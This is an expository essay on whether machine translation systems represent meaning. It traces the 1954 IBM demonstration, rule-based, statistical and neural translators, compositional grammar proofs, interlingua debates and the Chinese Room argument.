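# Do Machine Translation Systems Represent Meaning?

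## Translation systems and what representing meaning involves

Machine translation is the use of computer programs to turn a text in one language into a text in another that means the same, or nearly. Its first public demonstration took place in New York on 7 January 1954. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentence "Mi pyeryedayem mislyi posryedstvom ryechyi" onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed the correct translation, "We transmit thoughts by means of speech".

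There are two possible explanations for a success like this by any translation system. The system may have represented the meaning of the Russian sentence, with an internal state that stood for the claim about thoughts and speech, and then put that claim into English. Or it may have used only a surface mapping, a rule or learned function from the words and grammar of one language to those of another, with no state in between that stands for what is said. Both explanations predict the same English output, so the output can't show which is correct.

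We know how the 1954 machine worked because its designers described it. According to IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the demonstration, the machine held 250 Russian words and six rules, and code numbers attached to the words triggered the rules. For example, the Russian word "o" can mean "about" or "of". Its dictionary entry carried the code 141, an instruction to look back for a 241, which selected "about", or a 242, which selected "of". The entry for "nauka" (science) carried 242, so "nauka o" came out as "science of". Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, describes how the program handled the stem "ugl-", which occurs in the Russian words for both "coal" and "angle". The program chose between them by a code on the ending, so "ugla" gave "angle" and "uglya" gave "coal". The machine stored no information about coal or angles beyond the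 words and their codes.

Before anyone programmed the computer, the linguists gave the sentences and instructions to officials in Washington who knew no Russian, and the officials worked out the right translations by hand. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, still announced that the experiment had shown "meaning conversion" to be feasible, while IBM conceded in the same press release that the machine could not think independently. Both statements can be true, because an English reader did learn what the Russian sentences meant, but the linguists had done the thinking about meaning when they assigned the codes. Later systems that use neural networks are harder to judge because nobody assigns the codes.

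### Four families of translation systems

The 1954 machine was a small rule-based system. Larger systems added grammar. They looked up each word, worked out the sentence's structure, applied rules to turn it into a structure the target language allows, and filled in the words. Good rules can preserve meaning in this way without representing it. Some designers went further and had the program convert each sentence into an interlingua, a representation of its content that is the same for every language, and then generate the translation from that. But the rules needed exceptions, and the exceptions needed their own exceptions, until developers could no longer keep track of them.

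Statistical systems, which IBM researchers introduced around 1990, replaced most of the handwritten rules with counts over parallel text, that is, texts in two languages that are translations of each other. The system first lines up the words in paired sentences and estimates how often each corresponds to which. Given a new source sentence S, it searches for the target sentence T that maximises

P(S | T) × P(T).

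The first factor is the probability of S as a translation of T, estimated from the parallel text. The second is the probability of T occurring in the target language, which can be estimated from text in that language alone. For the German sentence "Das Haus ist klein", the first factor is higher for candidates with "house" than for candidates with "shell", because "Haus" lines up with "house" far more often. The second is higher for "the house is small" than for "small the house is". Both factors are estimated from text, and neither includes a term for the houses themselves.

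A dedicated translation model is a neural network that engineers train only to translate, using sentence pairs. The program splits the source sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, so a word's vector comes to depend on the words around it. One half of the network, the encoder, does this for the source sentence. The other half, the decoder, produces the translation one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors at every step. Balashov (2025), in *Translation in the Wild*, says a typical model of this kind has between 100 million and 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and suggests training a high-quality English–German model on tens of millions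 of sentence pairs.

A large language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, but it can also translate when asked. Most such models have no separate encoder. They take the request and the source sentence as a single stream of text and continue it to produce the translation. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) gives the example of a prompt with the words "translate to French sea otter", which a model continues with "loutre de mer".

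Training a dedicated translation model involves comparing its output with a human translation of the same sentence and adjusting the network to make that translation more probable. Training a large language model involves comparing its predicted word with the word that came next in the text, and nothing marks one passage as the translation of another. Balashov notes that 90 to 95 per cent of the text may be English. Although nobody taught the language model to map one language onto another, it may not need to grasp what sentences mean in order to translate, because it could learn a surface mapping from the bilingual web pages, language textbooks and abstracts in two languages in its training text. Balashov hypothesises that models learn both from translations that happen to stand close together and from separate texts in different languages on the same subject.

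The two kinds of network are less separate in practice than this description suggests. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from an annual machine translation contest, covers both submitted translation systems and general language models that the organisers prompted with a plain instruction. The organisers warned that the generic prompt might put the language models TowerLLM and EuroLLM at a disadvantage, because their developers had tuned them to particular translation instructions.

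### Weaver's proposal

The idea that translation might need no understanding is older than any of these systems. In 1947, Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that an article in Russian could be regarded as an English article in code. Wiener doubted the idea, replying that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague and their emotional and international connotations too extensive. Weaver (1949) developed the proposal anyway in *Translation*, a memorandum that set off much of the early research.

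Weaver began with a wartime story. A mathematician wrote a message of about 100 words in Turkish and enciphered it as columns of digits. A colleague who knew no Turkish, and did not know the message was in Turkish, deciphered it by the next day. Weaver took this to show that languages share statistical regularities that a method can exploit without knowledge of the language. But the colleague, who had recovered the whole text, understood none of it and reported failure because the letters looked like nonsense.

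The memorandum's most influential passage concerns ambiguity. Someone who reads a book through a mask with a hole one word wide cannot tell whether "fast" means "rapid" or "motionless". If the hole also shows N words on either side, the reader can decide once N is large enough. Weaver argued from the extreme case that a person who has read the whole book knows what its middle word means, provided the book is well written. The practical question was how small N could be. Weaver supposed that it might be zero in a mathematical article and larger in sociology. He also saw that no machine could simply store every phrase of 2N + 1 words, since a vocabulary of 2,000 words already allows eight billion three-word phrases.

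The argument shows only that context contains enough to settle a word's meaning for a reader who understands that context. It leaves open whether a program can extract the same answer from the neighbouring words when it treats them merely as forms. Still, the proposal describes later technology well. Schüle points out that a modern network gives "play" one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play", and that the span of text a model can take into account, which corresponds to Weaver's N, grew from about 512 tokens in early models to several hundred thousand by 2024.

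Weaver thought another approach was more promising than decoding. The memorandum ends with an image of people in tall closed towers who shout to one another with little success, although the towers share a basement where they could talk easily. Weaver suggested that translation from Chinese to Arabic should likewise go down to a universal basis of human communication and then back up. This basis is an interlingua, though Weaver did not use the word. The memorandum therefore contains both of the explanations that later researchers would set against each other. Weaver saw no conflict between them and treated decoding as a special case of the search for what languages have in common.

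### What "meaning" may name

People disagree about translation systems partly because "meaning" can refer to several things, and a translation may keep some of them and lose others.

The simplest aspect of meaning is reference, what an expression picks out in the world. "The evening star" and "the morning star" both refer to the planet Venus, so if meaning were only reference, "The evening star is the morning star" would be uninformative. The German logician Gottlob Frege therefore distinguished reference from sense, the way an expression presents what it refers to. "The evening star" presents Venus as a light in the evening sky, and "the morning star" presents it as a light in the morning sky. Schüle retells Frege's comparison with a telescope, in which the moon is the reference, the image in the lens is the sense, and the image on the observer's retina is a private idea that varies from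 person to person. Sense is public, since anyone who knows the language well enough can grasp it. An expression can also have a sense without a reference. "The least rapidly convergent series" refers to nothing, because for any convergent series there is another that converges more slowly. A translator who rendered the German "Morgenstern" as "evening star" would keep the reference but get the sense wrong.

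A sentence has truth conditions, the ways the world would have to be for it to be true. "Roads are constructed from concrete" and "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes", both from the 1954 demonstration, may both be true, but their truth conditions differ, so a translation that swapped one for the other would be useless. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether the patterns of activity inside a language model refer to objects, and whether they are true if the world is one way and false if it is another.

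Conceptual role is the meaning an expression has through its inferential and other relations to other expressions. Someone who accepts another sentence from the demonstration, "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", should accept that he was not at work at dawn and reject the claim that he never works. Conceptual-role theories, developed by Gilbert Harman, Ned Block and others, hold that patterns like these give the words their meaning.

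What a speaker intends is another kind of meaning. A guest who remarks that it is cold may want the host to shut the window. The philosopher Paul Grice analysed this kind of meaning as an intention to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. A word-for-word translation of the guest's remark can fail to convey the request if speakers of the other language do not make requests that way.

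The last sense is the felt experience of understanding, which a Russian reader has when reading the sentence about thoughts and speech, and which the operator in 1954 did not have while punching it. Most people have this sense in mind when they deny that a machine understands anything. It is also much of what makes the Chinese Room persuasive, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who follows rules for Chinese symbols without knowing Chinese.

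### When an internal state represents something

Engineers call almost any internal state of a neural network a "representation", and in that sense translation models trivially have representations. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, borrows a stricter notion from the philosophy of cognitive science. A state represents a property of the input if it carries information about that property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could in principle be wrong. Harding presents these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a finished definition.

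Information has an exact measure. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information,

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X), the entropy of X, is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Take "ugl-" again, and suppose it is equally likely to belong to the word for coal or the word for angle. The uncertainty is one bit. The ending removes all of it, so the ending carries one bit of information about which word the writer used.

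Information in this sense is so common that representation must also require use. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A person who navigates by the map relies only on what it shows of the streets, so on Yetman's account it represents the streets and not the ink. The same distinction applies to experiments on networks. Probing (training a simple classifier to read something off internal states) gives evidence about what information the states carry, and activation patching (copying a state from one run into another) gives evidence about whether the network uses it.

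The possibility of error separates representing from indicating. Smoke in a forest means fire, but if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls these natural and non-natural meaning. Yetman's list of conditions has no separate entry for error, but one seems worth including for translation, because much of the evidence consists of mistranslations, which can arise in different ways. In 2018 a professional translator, writing in Popula, ran the opening of a Borges story through Google Translate. Borges describes shelves scarcely higher than a normal librarian ("un bibliotecario normal"), but the system produced "a normal bookcase". An internal state may have misrepresented the librarian as a bookcase. The state may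 instead have been right, and the part of the network that writes English may have overridden it because bookcases are likelier in a sentence about shelves, which is close to the translator's guess. Or there may have been no state that stood for either. The system misrepresented what Borges wrote only if the first explanation is correct.

Even a thermostat, which understands nothing, meets the three conditions for representing temperature. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes, so the bend carries information about the temperature of the room. The thermostat uses that information, since the strip closes a circuit and starts the furnace when the room gets cold. The strip can also be wrong. If a lamp beside it keeps it warm, the furnace stays off even when the room is freezing.

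Even this modest verdict is open to dispute. The reading of the strip under the lamp matches the strip's own temperature but not the room's, and we can call it wrong only because the manufacturer put the strip there to track the room. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) similarly questions whether the thermometer represents temperature in itself or only for the people who read it. Philosophers call the general difficulty the disjunction problem. If a fox in bad light also triggers the state that supposedly means "dog", we need a reason not to say that the state means "dog or fox" and was therefore correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposed answers appeal to normal conditions, natural selection or learning, but none has won general agreement.

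A printed bilingual dictionary meets only two of the three conditions. The entry that pairs "nauka" with "science" carries information about how Russian and English speakers use the two words, and it could be wrong, for instance because of a misprint. But only the reader uses that information, not the book. Any meaning the entry has is derived from an arrangement among people, like the meaning of a percentage sign. If the same entry is put into the IBM 701, the program does use it. With a suitable standard of error, which the linguists supplied, the machine's glossary then meets all three conditions. But it represents only that a certain English word is the right counterpart of a certain Russian one, and nothing about science itself.

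The two explanations of translation therefore disagree about whether any of a system's states stands for what the sentence says. Both can allow that the system has representations, since even one that maps forms to forms may well represent nouns, verb endings and word pairs. For a neural network, the answer also depends on where the standard of error comes from, and training is the obvious candidate. This fits a dedicated translation model well. Engineers trained its states to serve translation, so a state that leads to a wrong translation has failed to do what it was trained to do. Language models are a less clear case because they are trained mainly to predict the next word, and later rounds of training often have other targets. Harding also leaves open whether a task that a model picks up from a prompt can set a standard at all.

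### A ladder of claims

"This system represents meaning" can thus make claims of very different strength. The five below are ordered from weakest to strongest for convenience, but each claim does not necessarily imply the one before it. The thermostat's strip arguably tracks temperature itself, yet it has no inferential relations to anything. Some philosophers, whose theories Goldstein and Levinstein set aside, hold that representation depends on conscious experience, and they would put the last claim first.

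1. Translations of a sentence share an internal state. When a network processes "Roads are constructed from concrete" and the Russian original, its states are more alike than they are for two unrelated sentences. This concerns information only. The likeness might come from a shared topic, and the network might make no use of it.

2. The system uses the shared state to translate. If an experimenter replaced it with the state for "Houses are constructed out of brick", the output would turn into a sentence about houses and brick, whatever the target language. A system like this has a working interlingua for those sentences, but the state could still be no more than a code for which words go together.

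3. The state has a conceptual role. It affects what the system does with other sentences as well, so that a system in the state for "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" also answers that Vladimir was not there at dawn. Translation by itself seldom calls for this.

4. The state refers. It is about roads and concrete, not just about the words "roads" and "concrete", and it is true or false depending on how roads are built. To defend this claim one needs an account of grounding, the connection between words and the things they are about, whether through perception or through a community's use of the words.

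5. The system has the felt experience of understanding. None of the other claims implies this, and evidence from outputs or internal states bears on it only through some theory of which physical states come with experience.

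## How rules that match grammar to grammar can preserve meaning

A system can translate correctly even if none of the stronger claims on this ladder is true of it. A very small grammar is enough to prove this.

Take a program that translates English into Irish, a language that puts the verb first. It has ten noun pairs (cat–cat, dog–madra, horse–capall, farmer–feirmeoir, priest–sagart, doctor–dochtúir, boy–buachaill, girl–cailín, king–rí, poet–file), five verb pairs (sees–feiceann, hears–cloiseann, follows–leanann, praises–molann, kisses–pógann) and one paired sentence rule:

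the N₁ V the N₂ ↔ V an N₁ an N₂

To translate "The farmer praises the horse", the program matches the sentence against the left side of the rule, which makes "farmer" N₁, "praises" V and "horse" N₂. It then swaps each word for its partner and fills in the right side to get "Molann an feirmeoir an capall". With ten possible subjects, five verbs and ten possible objects, these 16 entries can translate 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 sentences. An eleventh noun pair would add 105 more.

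Nothing in the program is about farmers or horses. If someone swapped the Irish words paired with "dog" and "horse", the program would run exactly as before but translate true sentences into false ones, and no part of it would detect the error.

### Why the translations keep their truth conditions

Write ⟦x⟧ for the meaning of an expression x. The proof rests on two assumptions.

1. The two words in each pair have the same meaning, so that ⟦horse⟧ = ⟦capall⟧.
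2. The two halves of each rule pair combine meanings in the same way. That is, for each rule pair there is one function f that gives the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts, in both languages. For the sentence rule, f takes the meanings of "farmer", "praises" and "horse" and returns a truth condition, that the farmer praises the horse.

The proof is by induction on the number of rules that went into building an expression. If that number is zero, the expression is a single word and its translation is its partner, which has the same meaning by assumption 1. Now suppose that translation preserves the meaning of everything built with fewer than n rules, and take an expression built with n. The last rule joined some parts x₁, …, xₖ, whose translations are y₁, …, yₖ. Each part took fewer than n rules, so ⟦xᵢ⟧ = ⟦yᵢ⟧ for every i. By assumption 2,

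⟦whole⟧ = f(⟦x₁⟧, …, ⟦xₖ⟧) = f(⟦y₁⟧, …, ⟦yₖ⟧) = ⟦translation of the whole⟧.

If the whole is a sentence, its translation is therefore true in exactly the same circumstances.

For the 500 sentences, the induction has only one step. It does more work once the grammar has a rule that can apply to its own output, such as "the N says that S" paired with "deir an N go S". The program can then translate "The king says that the priest says that the cat sees the dog", and there is no longest sentence, but the proof covers them all. (The Irish half also has to change the first letters of some verbs after "go", so "feiceann" becomes "bhfeiceann". This affects only the form, and f stays the same.)

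This new rule also requires the words in each pair to match more closely. Suppose a German–English version pairs "Morgenstern" with "evening star", which differs only in sense. Simple statements about the planet would still be true or false as before. But a king who said that the morning star was bright may not have said that the evening star was, so a true report of what he said could become false in translation. The words in a pair must therefore share whatever kind of meaning the rules operate on. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of meaning, such as what a guest hopes to achieve by remarking that it is cold.

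Some verbs don't fit the general rule. The Spanish for "The girl likes the horse" is "A la niña le gusta el caballo", roughly "To the girl is pleasing the horse", with the horse as the grammatical subject. A Spanish version of the program that listed "likes–gusta" among its ordinary verbs would produce "La niña gusta el caballo", which is wrong. The remedy is to take "likes" off the list and give it its own rule pair:

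the N₁ likes the N₂ ↔ a ART N₁ le gusta ART N₂

Here ART is the Spanish article that matches the noun. Both halves are true exactly when N₁ likes N₂, so assumption 2 holds and the proof still works without changes. The program still has no information about liking. Someone who knew both languages noticed the mismatch and wrote the extra rule.

### Rosetta and Grammatical Framework

In the 1980s, researchers at Philips in Eindhoven built a translation system called Rosetta on this principle. Landsbergen (1982), in *Machine Translation Based on Logically Isomorphic Montague Grammars*, explains it with the phrase "the Italian girl". One English rule puts the adjective before the noun, and another adds "the". In Italian, one rule puts the adjective after the noun and adjusts its ending, and another adds the matching article. Each Italian rule performs the same operation on meanings as its English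 partner. Rosetta can therefore translate the phrase by finding the words and rules that produced it, then applying the partner Italian rules to the partner Italian words, which gives "la ragazza italiana". Landsbergen called grammars that match in this way isomorphic.

A later summary, *Compositional Translation Revisited* (Landsbergen, 1998), says the method guarantees the same truth-conditional meaning "if the grammars are correct and correctly related", which is what the proof's two assumptions require. To relate the grammars correctly, the team added a special rule to the Dutch grammar, because Dutch uses an adverb, "graag", where English uses the verb "like". *The Rosetta Project* (Landsbergen, 1989) says that translation into German would presumably not have needed this rule.

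The guarantee also had gaps. The team could not prove that every sentence Rosetta analysed correctly would receive a translation. When the grammar allowed several translations, Rosetta produced all of them, because rules like these can't resolve ambiguity. Choosing the best translation takes knowledge of the world and the context.

Grammatical Framework, which began at Xerox in 1998 and is still in use, gives all its languages a single shared tree, called the abstract syntax. In *Abstract Syntax as Interlingua* (2020), Ranta, Angelov and colleagues show one tree for "John loves Mary" that comes out in Latin as "Ioannes Mariam amat", with the verb last, in Arabic with the verb first, and in Dutch as "Jan heeft Marie lief", with the verb in two pieces around the object. To translate, the program parses the source sentence into the tree and then puts the tree into words with the rules of the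 target language. Those rules must satisfy

(F t₁ … tₙ)* = F* t₁* … tₙ*

where F is a way of combining the subtrees t₁ to tₙ, and the star means "as expressed in this language". In other words, the wording of a whole depends only on the wordings of its parts. This is a condition on form, and it does not guarantee that meaning survives. The Italian for "I like this" is "questo mi piace" ("this pleases me"), so a tree that recorded only subject, verb and object would give the wrong result. For a particular subject area, developers therefore write a second, semantic grammar. In the example that Ranta and colleagues give, "Like" takes a person and an object and returns a fact. The English rule makes the person the subject, while the Italian rule makes the person the indirect object of "piacere", which is the same repair as for "gustar". The grammar also rejects "beer likes John", since beer is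 not a person.

How well this works depends on how much of the text the semantic grammar covers. Ranta and colleagues describe a project that translated Swedish descriptions of buildings into Finnish, German and Spanish. Where the semantic grammar applied, the system scored 75 to 77 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. The references here were corrected versions of the system's own output. Google Translate, which was not yet neural for Swedish and Finnish, scored 28 to 37 on the same material. Where the system fell back on cruder grammars, it scored 31 to 39. In an open contest in 2015, a general English–Finnish version with no grammar for the subject area scored 4.8, and the winner scored 16.

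Mathematics suits the method better. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) describes a program that turns theorems from proof-checking software into English, French, German and Swedish sentences, such as "Then ab + bc is even for all integers b". The input is in a formal language with explicit rules, so a grammar can in principle cover all of it.

### Where the meaning lies

In Rosetta and Grammatical Framework, a sentence and its translation share a state, the tree, which the systems use to translate, so the first two claims on the ladder hold for them. This does not by itself show that the meaning is in the tree.

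But a system can produce the same translations without one. Ranta and colleagues point out that early compilers, which translate programming languages into machine code, often worked directly from the text without building a tree, and that computer scientists designed paired grammars for this kind of direct translation. Hendriks and Huijsen show in *Completeness of Compositional Translation* that Rosetta can also be modeled as a mapping straight from the source grammar to the target grammar.

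The tree also records how someone built the sentence, which is not quite the same as what the sentence means. "The farmer praises the horse" and "The horse is praised by the farmer" have the same truth conditions, but a grammar with a separate rule pair for the passive gives them different trees. The trees might stand for something finer than truth conditions, closer to Frege's sense, but they would still have almost no conceptual role, because nothing in a translation grammar connects the two trees or lets a program infer anything about one from the other.

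The designers' knowledge of both languages explains how they matched "girl" with "ragazza", but it isn't what makes the match correct. Finding such matches takes skill, and *Handling non-compositionality in multilingual CNLs* (2014) describes how difficult it is to design an abstract syntax that suits every language without later changes. But if a random process had produced the same 16 entries for English and Irish, the proof would apply equally well, because it depends only on the pairing and what the words mean. The words get their meanings from how English and Irish speakers use them, so on this view the meaning lies with the speakers rather than the designers, and the pairing preserves it. In a neural network, training takes the place of the designers and may likewise produce only a good pairing.

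### The case for analysing meaning

Some researchers wanted the program itself to work out what a text was about. In *Treatment of Meaning in MT Systems*, Nirenburg and Goodman describe KBMT-89, a system they helped build at Carnegie Mellon University. It converted each text into an artificial language whose terms stood for concepts in a model of the subject area, and recorded the speaker's attitude and the relations between clauses. The program then planned and wrote the translation from this representation.

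A model of the subject area can help a system choose between possible translations of a word. Russian translates "put" as "položit'" for putting something down flat and "postavit'" for putting it upright. A word list can only offer both, but a system with information about objects could work out that a glass usually goes upright. Japanese writes "aunt" with different characters for a parent's older and younger sister, and a system that had stored the family's ages could choose between them. An interlingua of this kind has a conceptual role, because the system draws conclusions from it. Such an interlingua was also very hard to produce. KBMT-89 could not complete the analysis of a text automatically and needed a person to help it through an interactive program.

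By 1990, when Nirenburg and Goodman published their defence of this approach, many of their colleagues thought it impossible or unnecessary. Nirenburg and Goodman listed eight objections in order, each of which applies if the one before it is wrong. The first is that translation is impossible, the second is that it is possible but doesn't require meaning, and the third is that it requires meaning but meaning can't be defined. The last is that a system based on meaning would produce paraphrases, not translations. Nirenburg and Goodman accepted this last point because they considered a translation to be a paraphrase in another language.

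The most important objection here is that translation doesn't require meaning. IBM's statistical group held this view and proposed to work from a large glossary of fixed phrases, using context to choose between alternatives. Nirenburg and Goodman replied with the English word "lead". Suppose in some text the word corresponds to the Russian for "cable" 17 times and to the Russian for the metal six times. Always choosing the more frequent translation would mistranslate every mention of the metal. The choice has to depend on context, which someone then has to describe in terms of words, grammar or meanings. Nirenburg and Goodman predicted that researchers using the statistical approach would in this way rediscover the existing designs, including the interlingua.

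Other opponents argued that a program can often leave an ambiguity alone. The Spanish "centro" becomes "Zentrum" in German whichever sense the writer had in mind. A program can translate "I saw a man on the hill with a telescope" phrase by phrase into some languages without determining who had the telescope. Nirenburg and Goodman answered that this depends on the pair of languages. "Centro ciudad" should be "downtown" in colloquial English, and a Russian translator has to know who had the telescope to choose the right prepositions and cases. They also reexamined an opponent's evidence, 200 short English phrases with Bulgarian translations. About 150 were not ambiguous, about 25 kept their ambiguity in Bulgarian, and the other 25 did not, so roughly half of the ambiguous phrases needed a decision.

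These replies show that something must determine which sense a word has, but not that it must be a representation of what the text is about. The neighbouring words may be enough, as Weaver had supposed, and the systems that replaced hand-built ones used them. However, the prediction about rediscovery has held up better than one might expect. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that large language models translate through internal features that several languages share, although nobody designed an interlingua for them.

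Nirenburg and Goodman also criticized systems without an interlingua for "recognizing meaning without representing it", but the phrase is a fair description of how the English–Irish program can translate correctly.

### Compositionality as an explanation of machine translation

The argument that translation doesn't require understanding has returned since neural networks became the main method of machine translation. In *Understand Machine's Understanding*, Shen, Wang and Luo (2025) respond to Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2018 that Google Translate lacked understanding. They attribute machine translation's success to compositionality, the regular way people build sentences from parts. If a system learns from parallel text how each language combines its parts, and how the parts and combinations correspond, it can translate well without human-like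 understanding.

Shen and colleagues argue that even human translators can manage without understanding, for instance when they translate an advanced mathematics paper whose proofs they can't follow. They add that translation quality has historically risen as designers stopped imitating the way people grasp a meaning and then express it. They also hold that ambiguity arises only for someone trying to determine meanings. A rule-based system has to list what "bank" means in every combination of words, and the number of combinations grows very quickly, whereas a system that learns from parallel text only estimates which words go together. They report that Google Translate used the Chinese for a river bank in "The trees along the bank all turned green", but the Chinese for a financial bank when the trees were along the bank's parking lot instead.

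The induction proof supports part of this, since a system that has learned a correct pairing of words and rules will preserve truth conditions whether or not it understands anything. But the proof doesn't show that neural networks have learned such a pairing and nothing else. The historical argument has the same weakness, because a system may learn to represent meaning that engineers no longer program into it. The translator of the mathematics paper may not understand why the theorem is true, but still understands "if", "every" and most of the sentences. Systems also have to resolve ambiguity, whether or not they try to understand. Chinese has no single word for both a river bank and a financial bank, so a system translating "bank" into Chinese has to choose one meaning. Shen and colleagues conclude that machines have their own kind of understanding, so their disagreement with Hofstadter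 is partly about what "understanding" means.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

If translation only required matching grammars, a good grammar book and a dictionary might be enough to learn it. Tanzer and colleagues tested this with Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts. They gave large language models a linguist's grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and some paired sentences, and asked them to translate to and from English. The models did moderately well, though worse than a person who had learned from the same materials.

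A grammar book contains both explanations and many example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, separated the two and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored translations of 100 test sentences with chrF++, a 0-to-100 measure of how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of a reference translation.

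| Material given to the model | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's parallel examples and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's examples with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The parallel material makes up less than a fifth of the book's text, but on its own it accounts for 19.8 of the 23.4 points that the whole book added to the score for translation into Kalamang. Into English, it added slightly more than the whole book did. The explanations doubled the score into Kalamang, but a plain word list did better. When the examples came with glosses, which label the pieces of each word, they scored only 0.7 points below the whole book into Kalamang. A gloss is itself grammatical analysis. In the Kalamang for "The dog ate the fish", for example,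 it marks the ending that shows that the fish is the object. Aycock and colleagues conclude that the model made no effective use of the explanations for translation.

This result leaves open whether language models can match grammar to grammar, and whether the model relied on meaning. A model that has seen more than a thousand paired sentences could infer that objects take a certain ending and come before the verb, and then apply this as a rule. The pairs also link Kalamang words to English ones, so the model could apply to the Kalamang words whatever it already has for the English ones, whether that is meaning or only patterns of use. The result may also be partly due to grammar books, which linguists write to describe languages rather than to teach them. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), a linguist and a language model had similar scores, and the study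 suggests that parallel sentences may be a better model of a language than a grammar is.

A more direct test gives a model the paired rules themselves. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) generated pairs of artificial languages from grammars like the English–Irish one above, but with invented words. They put a whole grammar into the prompt with one sentence to translate, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the grammar's translation. With the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, GPT-5 was nearly perfect. It made little difference whether the target language's word order was subject–verb–object, object–verb–subject or verb-final.

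The invented words refer to nothing, so a model that translates them correctly can't be relying on what the sentence is about. GPT-5 can therefore map one grammar to another by form alone, at least on a small scale. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand rules that Petty and colleagues think a human language needs. Most of the errors involved vocabulary: wrong words from the target language, made-up words, and source words left untranslated. If language models translate between English and French by matching grammars, they must have learned the mapping in training, since they handle a mapping with thousands of rules poorly when they read it from a prompt.

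## Philosophical arguments on whether text alone can supply meaning

GPT-5 could translate between small invented languages using form alone. Several philosophers and linguists have argued that form is all a system trained on text can ever have, while others disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that language-technology researchers split about evenly in 2022 on whether a model trained on text alone could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Most of the arguments are not about translation, and some change when the system only has to translate.

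### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) was replying to some researchers' claim that programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale understood the short stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. The programs could answer such questions too, because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

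Searle imagined doing the computer's job by hand. He sits in a locked room with a supply of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. When people outside pass in more Chinese symbols, the rules tell him which ones to pass back, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and the symbols going out are answers as good as a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

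1. If running the right program is enough for understanding, then there is a program for Chinese that would make anything that ran it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough for understanding.

The systems reply targets the second premise. The whole system of Searle, rule book and scratch paper runs the program, and that system might understand Chinese even though Searle doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. But someone who had memorised the rules might have two minds in one head. The philosopher David Cole pointed out that if people asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not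 be Searle's own. So even if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, it remains an open question whether something else in him does.

Proponents of the robot reply accept Searle's argument about a computer that only handles text, but they argue that a computer inside a robot with a camera and arms could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them, as a child does. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols to look up, and he wouldn't know that they came from a camera. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of connection to the world, but it doesn't follow that every kind is wrong.

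Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, ask what the rule book in Searle's Chinese room contains. If it contains an exact simulation of a person who speaks both Chinese and English, and Searle works out by hand what the simulated person does next, his own ignorance of Chinese seems like a detail. Searle would deny that a simulated speaker understands anything, as he did in a similar case with water pipes in place of nerve cells. Still, a simulated speaker and the 250-word glossary of 1954 both count as programs, and it would be surprising if a single thought experiment settled whether either understands language.

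### If the room translates

In *The Game*, the Soviet science fiction writer Dneprov (1961) had already imagined a version of the Chinese room that translates. A professor seats 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium and has them pass binary numbers to one another for hours according to rules. The next day he reveals that they were acting as the parts of a computer and had translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, though none of them knows Portuguese. A delegate objects that nobody ever said a single neuron has thoughts, which anticipates the systems reply by almost twenty years. The professor responds by asking whether the air over the stadium was full of "machine superthoughts".

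Translation makes Searle's second premise much easier to accept. A 16-entry rule book is enough to translate 500 English sentences into Irish, whereas one might doubt that any rule book could answer every question about every story unless following it amounted to understanding. The officials in Washington who worked through the 1954 instructions by hand were in a real version of Searle's Chinese Room, with Russian in place of Chinese.

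The systems reply is also weaker when the room translates instead of answering questions. Cole's case for a second mind relies on answers that express somebody's beliefs and memories. If the room translates "I had rice for breakfast", the claim is the original writer's, and the translation gives no reason to think that a mind in the room had breakfast or believes anything about it.

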